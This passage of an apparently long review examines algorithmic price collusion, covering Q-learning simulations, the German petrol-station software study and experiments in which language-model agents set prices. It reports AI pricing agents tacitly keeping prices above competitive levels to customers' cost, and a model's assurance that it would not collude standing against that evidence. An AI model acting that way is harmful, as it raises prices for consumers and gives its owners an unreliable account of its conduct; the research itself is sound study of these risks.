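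In their most important test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for more profitable ways to cheat than a one-period price cut. Such a cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. But when they calculated the best long-run strategy against each rival's fixed behaviour, it earned 17.5% more, on average, than the algorithm was earning. Retaliation could therefore deter a one-period cut, but it wouldn't deter a manager that knew how its rival would react and planned around it.

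Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same level or cycle from any starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as a sign that the recovery is mechanical, but a forgiving punishment scheme would do the same, since its purpose is to restore high prices. They also accept that a genuine scheme may punish any departure, including a price rise.

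The 17.5% is harder to explain away and difficult to reconcile with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their main runs neither algorithm could improve on its strategy along the path that prices took, and that the average loss was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only one-step changes. Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which sounds more demanding. Running both calculations on the same algorithms would settle the question. Longer training explains part of the gap. The possible gain fell to 10.4% in pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, but there were only five such pairs.

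### Faster learners

Newer methods replace the table of estimates with a neural network, so one observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes work by Hettich in which such a network learned to collude sooner than ordinary Q-learning but ended with lower profits. Profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten firms.

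Frick used a method called soft actor-critic. One network estimates the value of each price, and another chooses a price, which can be any number in the permitted range. The method also experiments more where its estimates are poor. Frick ran 100 simulations in Calvano and colleagues' market for 50,000 periods each, or about six years of hourly prices, compared with a century.

The algorithms colluded less, however, with an average Δ of about 30% and individual runs ranging from 10% to 60%. Frick puts the gain from choosing prices at random at 40%, because most of the permitted prices are above the competitive benchmark. In 36% of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was not profitable. This share had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so the 36% alone isn't good evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

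The better evidence comes from the runs where cheating didn't pay. When one algorithm cheated, its rival cut its price at once, and both then raised their prices in small matching steps. Where cheating did pay, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so even a careful owner might not notice missing it.

Another method, proximal policy optimisation, was the fastest to reach high prices in Frick's simulations, with a Δ above 80% after about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly prices. It belongs to a family of methods that developers also use to fine-tune large language models. But the algorithms using it charged high prices whatever their rivals did. The collusion was therefore spurious, because a rival could have undercut them without being punished.

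Newer methods weaken the objection that algorithms learn to collude too slowly, but don't remove it. Six years is still a long time in a market where costs, products and competitors change, and none of these changed in Frick's simulations. Two to three years would be closer to what economists have found at German petrol stations, where margins rose gradually after competing stations adopted pricing software.

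Frick's algorithms also maximised average profit per period, with no discount factor. This avoids making next year's profit worth almost nothing, as even a δ of 0.99 per half-hour would, but it makes the manager as patient as possible. In the earlier formulas, δ* stays below 1 for every peer weight below 1, so a manager trained this way could sustain full collusion at any of those weights.

Limited stock could make collusion easier or harder. A firm that can't serve extra customers gains little by undercutting, but it also can't flood the market to punish a rival. Klein describes two simulations with different results. In Xie and Chen (2004), algorithms set prices and inventories while ignoring their competitors and settled into a stable Nash equilibrium. In Abada and Lambin (2020), algorithms bought and sold stored goods under capacity limits, as energy traders do, and prices stayed above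 the competitive level. *Learning to Charge More* reports that Abada and Lambin attributed such outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

### What a profit-only reward leads to

An owner can't assume that an AI manager will compete just because it is rewarded only on its own firm's profit and can't talk to its rivals. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, a typical price was 1.78, which is 21% above the competitive benchmark. But no simulation described here shows independently developed algorithms reaching such prices quickly in a market that keeps changing.

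A more capable manager could raise or lower prices. It might find the 17.5% gain that the simple algorithms were missing and start a price war to get it. It might also understand why a price war is worth avoiding and make effective threats to prevent one. Unlike Q-learning algorithms, which start with no knowledge of markets, a language model has already learned about price wars in training.

A peer-relative reward could still affect high prices that are not supported by threats. In the example of spontaneous coupling, the algorithms returned to the high price because they had recorded a reward of 10 there and were earning 6 at the low one. At θ = 1 both outcomes give a reward of zero, which removes the incentive to return. At θ = 0.5 the rewards are 5 and 3, so the incentive is weaker but remains.

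A moderate peer weight might also reduce genuine collusion more than the formulas suggest. Under the formulas, full collusion remains sustainable at δ = 0.95 when θ is 0.5. But when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, profits began to fall well before δ reached the theoretical threshold. Learning algorithms may therefore become less able to collude as the gap between δ and δ* narrows. If so, a peer weight could lower prices even if δ* stays below the manager's δ. Only simulations that change the reward itself can test this.

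## Pricing software and margins at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence that pricing software weakens competition in real markets comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that adopting the software raised a station's margins, but only if the station had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted it. Software that had learned to collude would produce this pattern. But the researchers had to infer from prices which stations used the software, and their result depends on an assumption about petrol brands that is hard to check.

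### Who was using the software?

Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and websites and apps show the prices to drivers. The authorities were worried about high prices and tacit collusion. But the data also let each station see a rival's price cut almost at once, which makes retaliation easier.

A 2021 draft of the article, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, describes the method in detail and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. The average station charged €1.36 a litre for standard petrol and had a margin of 8.3 cents after subtracting taxes and the wholesale price.

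Trade publications suggested that AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but neither its suppliers nor the stations said who was using it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. They tracked the number of price changes, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. For each measure, they tested every week as a possible turning point and kept the week with the sharpest difference before and after it. They counted a station as an adopter if the turning points for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

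By this test, 3,323 stations (about 21%) adopted the software, more than half of them in the spring or summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine. Stations with a break in response time went from responding in 64 minutes to responding in 54, which is still slow for software that suppliers advertise as reacting rapidly.

The measures changed in the accepted version, which Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarised in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version drops the size of price changes and adds how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and local weather. It still finds that about 20% of stations adopted the software.

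### How much margins rose

A simple comparison in the 2021 draft shows that adopting the software had almost no effect on margins. But stations choose whether to adopt it, and adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors. If stations buy the software when they expect a difficult year, this comparison will make it look less profitable than it is.

The researchers dealt with this by using decisions made at the headquarters of brands such as Aral and Shell. A brand can train its stations and pay part of the cost of new technology, and its national plans shouldn't depend on what is about to happen at one station. Headquarters didn't announce their decisions either, so the researchers used the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted the software. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to adopt. The researchers then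 estimated the software's effect from the differences in adoption associated with the brand, which economists call an instrumental variable approach.

The 2021 draft gives these estimates, with each five-digit postcode treated as a separate market:

| Where the software was adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Any station | +0.8 cents a litre (about 9%) |
| The only station in its postcode | +0.3 cents, not statistically significant |
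| A station with competitors in its postcode | +0.9 cents (about 11%) |
| One station in a two-station postcode | no detectable change in the market's average |
| Both stations in a two-station postcode | +3.2 cents (about 38%) |

Pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank.

The published abstract reports the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, but gives no percentages. Clark and Ershov put the rise in the accepted version at about 15% for adopters overall and almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. A year later, MSI's announcement of a webinar by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gave the second figure as 30%.

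The estimate for two-station markets also varied across earlier drafts. During 2020, it went from nearly 30% in Assad and colleagues' July draft to 28% in September and 38% in December. The 28% figure, which also appeared in their CESifo working paper, is still cited, and the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* attributes it to the 2024 article. It is probably best not to give a figure more precise than "roughly 30% to 40%".

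The comparison with lone stations is weaker than it looks. In the 2021 draft, the 95% confidence interval for those stations runs from about −0.7 to +1.3 cents, which includes the 0.9 cents estimated for stations with competitors. Many of the lone stations also weren't monopolies. About 94% of all stations had a competitor within 5 km, so more than half of the 2,094 stations that were alone in their postcode must have had one.

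The argument about competition therefore depends mostly on the two-station markets. Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 such markets. In about 30 of those 100, both seemed to adopt in the same month, which might mean that one was only reacting to the other. But leaving these markets out didn't change the results.

### Are the breaks really adoption?

A sudden change in pricing shows that something changed at the station, but it may not have been the introduction of new software. In a companion paper on the method, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) themselves write that the software was "supposedly introduced in 2017".

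The researchers chose the three measures in the 2021 draft to match what a Danish supplier, a2i Systems, promised its customers. A German trade magazine reported that a2i's product had been on sale in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in the German market. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. One of the other suppliers, Kalibrate, had contracts with two brands in Germany.

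Some stations probably met the test by luck. If each station's three breaks fell in random weeks of the three-year sample, about one station in seven would have two of them within four weeks of each other. The real share is probably lower, because not every station had three significant breaks, and random breaks wouldn't cluster in mid-2017. But anything else that changed pricing across the industry that summer would also produce a cluster.

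Under the brand method, missing some adopters can make the estimated effect too large. Assad and colleagues argue that it would make the estimate too small, which is true of a simple comparison, but the brand method divides the change in margins by the change in *labelled* adoption. If the test identifies only half of the stations that adopted, the divisor is half what it should be, and the estimated effect is twice the true one. If adopting had no effect, mislabelling couldn't easily make it look as if it did.

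### Is the instrument valid?

The brand method works only if headquarters affect a station's margins solely through the software. I would expect a sceptic to attack this assumption first.

Suppose a brand instructed its stations in 2017 to change prices more often and stop undercutting their neighbours. Their pricing would change abruptly, the test would label many of them adopters, and their margins would rise, even though none of them used AI. Margins would also rise more where the rival's brand had made a similar decision.

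When Assad and colleagues replaced each station's brand with a random one, the effect disappeared, which rules out a general trend but not a change of strategy at particular brands. They also used the quality of local broadband in place of the brand, since most of this software runs in the cloud and needs a fast connection. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger. The broadband check is better evidence because a brand's strategy shouldn't depend on local internet speeds, but it covers only the effect on individual stations. The broadband data were too coarse to distinguish two stations in the same postcode, so the 38% estimate could not be checked this way.

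### Does the delay show learning?

In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude, and Frick also reads the gradual rise as a learning curve.

The simulations don't fit the time scale of petrol pricing well. A station that changes its price nine times a day does so about 3,300 times a year, while the Q-learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues needed 850,000 periods on average to converge. Commercial software might learn faster, partly because suppliers train it on past sales before a station starts using it.

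The delay is also hard to reconcile with the size of the effect. A market in which both stations had adopted by mid-2017 has about 18 months of later data. If margins stayed flat for the first 12 months, they would have to be almost 10 cents higher in the last six, more than double their earlier level, for the increase to average 3.2 cents over the whole period. The published estimates aren't simple averages, and some markets adopted earlier, so the two findings may be compatible. But the rise probably began sooner, or was smaller, than the two figures together suggest.

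People can also learn to coordinate gradually. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research on Australian petrol retailers who shared price data. A small group of stations came to raise prices first, the others followed over several days, and margins rose by roughly 30%. The research didn't study pricing software, so a slow rise of this size can be explained without an algorithm.

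Once two competing stations had both adopted pricing software, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut immediately with its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because a faster response to rivals is one of the signs used to identify adopters. But that doesn't explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

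Matching a rival's cut is milder than the retaliation in the simulations, where Q-learning algorithms went below the reduced price. It can still deter cuts, as in Green and colleagues' example of two stations that match each other's prices immediately. A programmer could also write a matching rule directly, without any learning. Brown and Mackay show in a model that simple algorithms responding to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

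### Better forecasts or a shared supplier

In two-station markets, the average margin didn't change when only one station adopted pricing software. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the software raises margins just by predicting demand better, because a station should then gain even if it adopts alone. However, the average would hide a gain for the adopter that came at its rival's expense.

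The data can't rule out that competing stations used the same software supplier. If both stations in a town bought the same product, it might push their prices up together because it processes the same information in the same way, or because its supplier designed it to avoid price wars. Either could happen without two independent algorithms learning to collude. The review *Algorithmic collusion* rated an early version of the German study only "weak positive" evidence and noted that it was unclear whether stations used the same algorithm. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether they did. The answer also matters legally, because the law may treat rivals that share a supplier differently from those that don't.

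### What the software was trying to achieve

Clark and Ershov describe the programs as seeking to maximise profit, but suppliers publish few details. One advertised higher long-term revenue and fewer price wars, while others mentioned maintaining market share. Station owners could set their own goals or a minimum price, though one supplier said that 80% to 90% of them kept the default settings.

The pricing system with the most detailed public description is a2i's. It collects prices, sales, traffic and weather, uses a neural network to predict the results of different prices, and then sets the price that best serves its objective. Rivals' prices go into the calculation, but the system has no explicit model of how rivals will react. The description leaves it unclear whether the objective is today's profit or profit over time. This matters because a program can reach a collusive equilibrium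 if it experiments and gives weight to future profit, but not if it learns only from its rivals' past behaviour and looks for the best price today.

None of these descriptions mentions subtracting rivals' profits. The German evidence is therefore about rewards with a peer weight θ near zero, and can't show how software with a positive θ would behave. A market-share target comes closest to a peer comparison, since a station that misses it has lost share to its rivals, but nobody outside the companies knows how many stations used one. The programs also set only prices, so they did much less than an AI manager would.

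### Germany's noon rule

No one seems to have independently replicated the study, and a replication now would have to account for different rules. On 1 April 2026, Germany introduced a fuel-price package that replaced seven or eight price peaks a day with a single rise at noon.

Economists at DICE, a research institute in Düsseldorf, and at ZEW in Mannheim compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change (DICE, *12 O'Clock Fuel Rule*, 2026). They found that petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, but couldn't reliably measure the effect on diesel. The study period was short, and some of the increase could have come from petrol prices still catching up with the rise in oil prices during the Iran conflict.

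If the estimate is right, a rule about when stations may raise prices had almost twice the effect on margins that Assad and colleagues found where two competitors both adopted software. Margins rose most at small chains and independent stations. In 2018, smaller brands were less likely than the largest ones to adopt the software, so software probably isn't the main explanation for the increase. A fixed time for price rises may make it easier for stations to raise prices together.

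### Electricity, advertising and rents

Field evidence from other markets mostly concerns rivals that share a supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studied companies that submit bids for battery operators in an electricity market. Bids from the same company moved together more than bids from different companies, and the gap widened after a reform in July 2025 gave bidders better information about the state of the market. After the reform, bids rose when electricity was scarce and fell when it was plentiful. Competing batteries should all respond to a shortage, so bids moving together doesn't necessarily mean that they are too high.

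In online advertising, the shared supplier works for the buyers. Assad and colleagues cite Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), who found that rival advertisers paid the platform less when they used the same bidding intermediary.

The evidence most closely related to an AI manager's reward comes from rental housing. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* cites a 2026 study by Calder-Wang and Kim, who found that a pricing algorithm used by competing landlords takes the competitors' profits into account. This corresponds to a negative θ in the reward formula.

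## Language models that set prices without talking to each other

Nobody outside the companies knows what goal the German petrol software was pursuing. In an experiment with language models, the researcher writes the goal and can read the reasons the model gives for each price. Pairs of agents told only to pursue long-run profit often charge well above the competitive benchmark within a few hundred periods, and adding one sentence to their instructions can change the price substantially. The results also vary a lot between models, and some models keep prices so high that their own firms lose profit.

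Language models resemble an AI manager more than Q-learning algorithms do, partly because they don't need hundreds of thousands of periods of training in a single market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) first tested GPT-4 as a monopolist, without telling it how demand depended on price. In all three runs it came close to the most profitable price within 100 periods. A language model can also be given its goal in ordinary words, as a human manager can, and it can make predictions about how a rival will react. Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have begun to use such tools, though none is known to reward its software for beating rivals.

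### One market and two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each period, each agent received its goal, its unit cost, a price ceiling, and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, because the model otherwise retains nothing between calls. It then wrote out its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that the rival was a computer program, and they couldn't exchange messages.

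The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. In the *profit version*, they also warned it against actions that "undermine profitability". In the *sales version*, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

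They ran each version 21 times and measured the last 50 periods. With the sales version, the average price was 1.69, and the profit gain (Δ) works out at about 0.55. With the profit version, prices were significantly higher and in some runs exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

The sales version gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit version whether undercutting usually sells more, all 20 answers were yes. The extra sentence seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

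When one firm used the sales version and the other used the profit version, the firm with the sales version charged less and earned more. An owner who compared the two managers would therefore prefer the sales version, even though firms earn less when both use it than when both use the profit version. This creates the same pressure towards lower prices as dismissing whichever manager ranks second.

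The latest revision of the study, from August 2026, repeats the profit version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79 and the average Δ was about 0.43, lower than GPT-4's Δ in the sales version. The median Δ was higher, at about 0.60, so a few runs with unprofitably high prices may have pulled the average down.

The wording also affected another model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs of each version. The two versions differ by a sentence or two. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs with the profit version and 29% of runs with the sales version, and the average price with the sales version was below the benchmark.

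An owner can't find out whether a model will collude by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

### Do the agents expect a price war?

The agents in the main experiment wrote 88,419 sentences of plans. Only 239 of those sentences mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and 60% of the 221 came from the profit version.

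A model's stated reasons may not determine its price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing its written plan would change the price. They reset each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its next price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, about 9% of the distance between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

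The content of the sentences must have mattered, because prices moved in opposite directions in the two sets of trials. Deleting the agent's other notes could also have moved prices, but the researchers did this in both sets, so it can't explain the difference in direction.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 agents act on their plans to avoid a price war, but weaker evidence that such plans explain the high prices, since fewer than one sentence in 300 mentioned a price war. The planted sentence raised prices by only 0.020 for profit-version agents, compared with 0.058 for sales-version agents. Fish and colleagues suggest the effect was smaller because profit-version agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without saying so. But the profit-version agents' prices were also higher to begin with, which left less room for an increase.

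A threat also has to be carried out. With the profit version, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower in one period, the other firm's was about 1 cent lower in the next, and this response shrank by roughly half in each later period. With the sales version, the response was about a fifth as large.

Retaliation on that scale wouldn't deter much. In the earlier example of a one-period cut from 1.78 to 1.60, the cheater gains 0.032 and would lose only about 0.019 over all later periods from a response this weak. This estimate covers only ordinary price movements, and the agents might react more strongly to a sudden large cut. A forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used would be a better test.

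### Leaving each other's products alone

Firms that sell several products can also avoid competing by dividing the products between them. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) with two firms, two products and agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product in which the other had the cost advantage. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls this explicit market division and notes that the agents had persistent memory.

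The textbook market shows why such a division can be profitable. Suppose demand for each product is as before, and each firm can make one product at no cost and the other at 0.2 a unit, with the costs reversed for its rival. If both firms sell both products, each product sells for 0.40, and each firm earns 0.16 on its lower-cost product and 0.04 on the other. If each firm sells only its lower-cost product, the price rises to 0.50 and each firm earns 0.25. A firm that re-enters its rival's market gains 0.0225 once and then loses 0.05 in every later round, so the firms can sustain the division at any discount factor above 0.31. An equally shared monopoly of one product is harder to sustain, because it requires a discount factor of 0.53.

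But specialisation isn't always collusion. A high-cost firm that cared only about the current round would still withdraw if the expensive product cost 0.5 or more a unit to make. The cost gap therefore determines how much of the withdrawal needs a strategic explanation.

A strong peer-relative reward would discourage managers from dividing markets this way. In the example with a cost of 0.2, two managers with a peer weight (θ) of 1 would each have a reward of zero while they kept the markets divided. Either could raise its reward to 0.16 by re-entering the rival's market, even though it would sell there at half its own cost.

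Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later built on this market in an experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Agents with different goals and information

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that collusion often weakens when the firms are less alike. Its agents competed in Calvano and colleagues' market and ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the firms' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. There were ten runs of each pairing, and five of each in a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

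| Pair of agents | Average price, DeepSeek | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory well. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive benchmark, and two short-sighted agents charged almost exactly the benchmark. Making one agent short-sighted cut the markup over the benchmark to 10%, and hiding one firm's past prices from the other cut it to 7%.

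A firm can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice, so hidden prices make collusion harder to sustain. If cheating gains *G* once, costs *L* in each round of a price war and is detected with probability ρ, the critical discount factor is G/(G + ρL). In the textbook market, a detection probability of one half raises it from 0.53 to 0.69. In the experiment, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices tended to keep its price unchanged, and the better-informed agent undercut it. However, rivals' prices are easy to see in many real markets, including the German petrol market.

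The GPT-5-mini column is harder to reconcile with the paper's argument. The monopoly price in this market is 1.92, but two patient agents charged 2.31. At 2.31, each firm would earn about 0.24 a period, barely more than the 0.22 it would earn under competition. Making one agent short-sighted lowered the price to 2.00, which is still above the monopoly price. Each firm would earn 0.33 at 2.00, almost the full monopoly profit, so the change seems to have brought the firms closer to a successful cartel even though customers paid less.

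The two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake. They charged 1.05 when the best price for immediate profit was about 1.47, and earned roughly a tenth of what they could have. An agent might misapply a peer weight in its prompt just as badly.

Vaguer instructions about time had no visible effect on prices. Fish and colleagues added a statement to the sales version that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the statement, though the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. The similar prices are less surprising given that preferring money sooner is compatible with any discount factor below 1, and in theory collusion in this market needs a discount factor of only about 0.40.

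*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also paired patient DeepSeek agents with Q-learning algorithms that had trained against each other. Prices ended 2% above the benchmark if the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. Prices in these pairs never settled, and the figures use the lower of the two prices in the final period, so the average price may have been somewhat higher. Similarly, trained Q-learning algorithms lost most of their ability to collude when researchers paired them with opponents they hadn't trained against.

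### More sellers

The paper concludes that collusion weakens as the number of agents grows and does not emerge with five. But it measures every price against 1.47, the competitive benchmark for two firms. That benchmark falls as firms join the market, and the monopoly price rises because each new firm adds another variety of the product. Recalculating both from the paper's demand formula gives a different result.

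| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Three agents charged the monopoly price. Four agents charged about 23% more than their own competitive benchmark, which is roughly the same markup as two agents. They took 542 periods to settle instead of 195. Five agents never settled, but their lowest price at the end was still about 15% above the benchmark. Adding sellers seems to bring prices closer to the competitive level, though less than a reader would conclude from the paper's own percentages.

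Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly reduced the price, which stayed 21% above the benchmark. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one gradually came to follow it. Both were versions of the same DeepSeek model, so the result is weak evidence about firms that buy their models from different companies.

### Four companies' models in one market

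Lee tested that case with four firms competing in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each firm used the cheapest available model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting. The instructions were a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit version. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

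| Agents in the market | Profit gain (Δ) | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

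The choice of model mattered more than whether the models were the same. Across all runs, mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini and Claude came closer to the monopoly profit when paired together than either did in single-model markets.

The figure for four GPT agents is negative because their prices drifted, usually to well above the monopoly level, and so many customers stopped buying that the firms earned less than they would have under competition. Customers were slightly worse off than they would have been with a cartel.

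Lee attributes the differences mostly to each model's starting price and when it stops adjusting. Gemini started with the highest price and lowered it, but seldom changed it after about 30 periods. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at a high price, unless GPT agents kept prices changing. Only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT agent settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one.

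Customers benefited most clearly in the market with one of each model, where prices ended near the competitive level in half of the runs. This result held in both batches of runs and, after correction for multiple comparisons, on one of Lee's two tests. None of the effects in the two-model markets was statistically significant on his main test after the correction, so the pattern across those markets is suggestive at best. All four models were also cheap and had little room to reason, and a firm that let an AI manager set its prices would probably pay for a better model.

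In the mixed markets, the firm that kept prices up usually earned less than the firms that followed it. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. An owner who judged managers against their rivals would replace Gemini with DeepSeek. If both Gemini owners did so, all four agents would be DeepSeek, and the average price in that market was 1.51, compared with 1.82 in the mixed one. In Klein's simulations, too, one firm always bore the cost of restoring the high price.

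### One price at a time, or a batch

The way a firm connects the model to its market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two set-ups, mainly in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper firm gets every customer. Firms in such a market have an especially strong incentive to undercut each other, and most simpler algorithms end up competing. The researchers paired seven of these simpler algorithms in every combination. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 markets without UCB, an unusual algorithm, had reached the competitive range.

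In one set-up, copied from Fish and colleagues, the language model read the full price history and set a new price every period. Two such agents could keep prices high even in this market. In the other set-up, the model received a summary of past results every 25 periods and gave a probability for each possible price. The software then drew prices from those probabilities until the next update. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

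The set-ups differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Bichler and colleagues suggest that a full record of the rival's prices makes a shared high price easy to recognise and keep, while an agent that sees summaries mostly learns that its attempts at higher prices fail. The second set-up is much cheaper to run because it calls the model only once every 25 periods. Owners who sell low-value goods might choose this more competitive arrangement just to save money.

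Mixed pairs behaved differently. In one case, an agent that used the full price history held a high price, while its rival, which couldn't see that price, learned to charge a little less. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Prices kept moving but could stay well above cost for both firms. An authority that reviewed only the model and its instructions would miss much of what determines the price.

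### Copies of the same model

When two firms use the same model, their prices can match before either has seen what the other does. In Lee's experiment, where the agents received nearly identical instructions, all 220 Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude agents opened at 2.50.

In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00. Each firm earned about 0.034 a period, less than half the competitive profit. A firm that cut its price to 1.80 on its own would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. In their notes, the agents wrongly described the price of 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

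Whether this is tacit collusion depends on why the price stays up. It is tacit collusion if the agents avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation, even if they got that expectation from the same training data. The expectation could be wrong. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents cut their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. Matching opening prices don't qualify as tacit collusion, because the agents have no history to react to and aren't deterring each other. A price that stays high because the agents have stopped experimenting doesn't qualify either, and is closer to the naive collusion that some simpler algorithms show.

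In their notes, Claude agents mentioned price wars in about 4% of periods and DeepSeek agents in 53%, yet all-Claude markets were much more profitable than all-DeepSeek ones. So the link that Fish and colleagues found when comparing two versions of their instructions doesn't hold when comparing models.

Copies could also keep prices high without any threat. A manager might reason that its rival runs on the same model and will therefore charge the same price. The monopoly price is then the best choice even if the firms compete only once. A peer weight θ below 1 wouldn't weaken this reasoning, because if the two profits are always equal, the reward is (1 − θ) times the firm's own profit, which is still highest at the monopoly price. At θ = 1 the reward is zero at every price, so the manager has no reason to prefer a high one.

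The experiments so far give little sign that agents reason this way. Two short-sighted DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price even though they were copies of the same model. Only patient copies charged more, which suggests that concern about the future accounted for most of the increase with that model. But researchers haven't generally told these agents that their rival is a copy, and an AI manager that bought its software from the industry's main supplier might well guess that it is.

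### Instructions to win

None of these experiments told an agent to earn more than its rival or made market share its goal, so they don't directly test a peer-relative reward. The sales version of Fish and colleagues' instructions comes closest. It kept profit as the goal but emphasized the customers an agent could win by undercutting, and this emphasis lowered prices.

The same researchers found a stronger effect in auctions. Two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and the winner paid its own bid. In half of the 24 runs, the researchers told the agents that lower bids mean higher profits when they win. In the other half, they told them that higher bids are more likely to win. Both sets of instructions made long-run profit the top priority. Average profit was 11.5% of the item's value with the first wording and 0.6% with the second.

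An explicit instruction to beat the rival would probably lower prices too, but it is hard to say by how much. In the two-firm market, managers that maximised their reward exactly would have a competitive price of 1.33 at θ = 0.5 and 1.25 at θ = 1, compared with 1.47 for managers that pursue only profit. Real agents might stay well above those prices, or they might cut too far, as the short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents did when they priced almost at cost. Testing this would be cheap, since Garra spent only about $100 on model calls for his whole study.

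## AI agents that run rival businesses and can talk to each other

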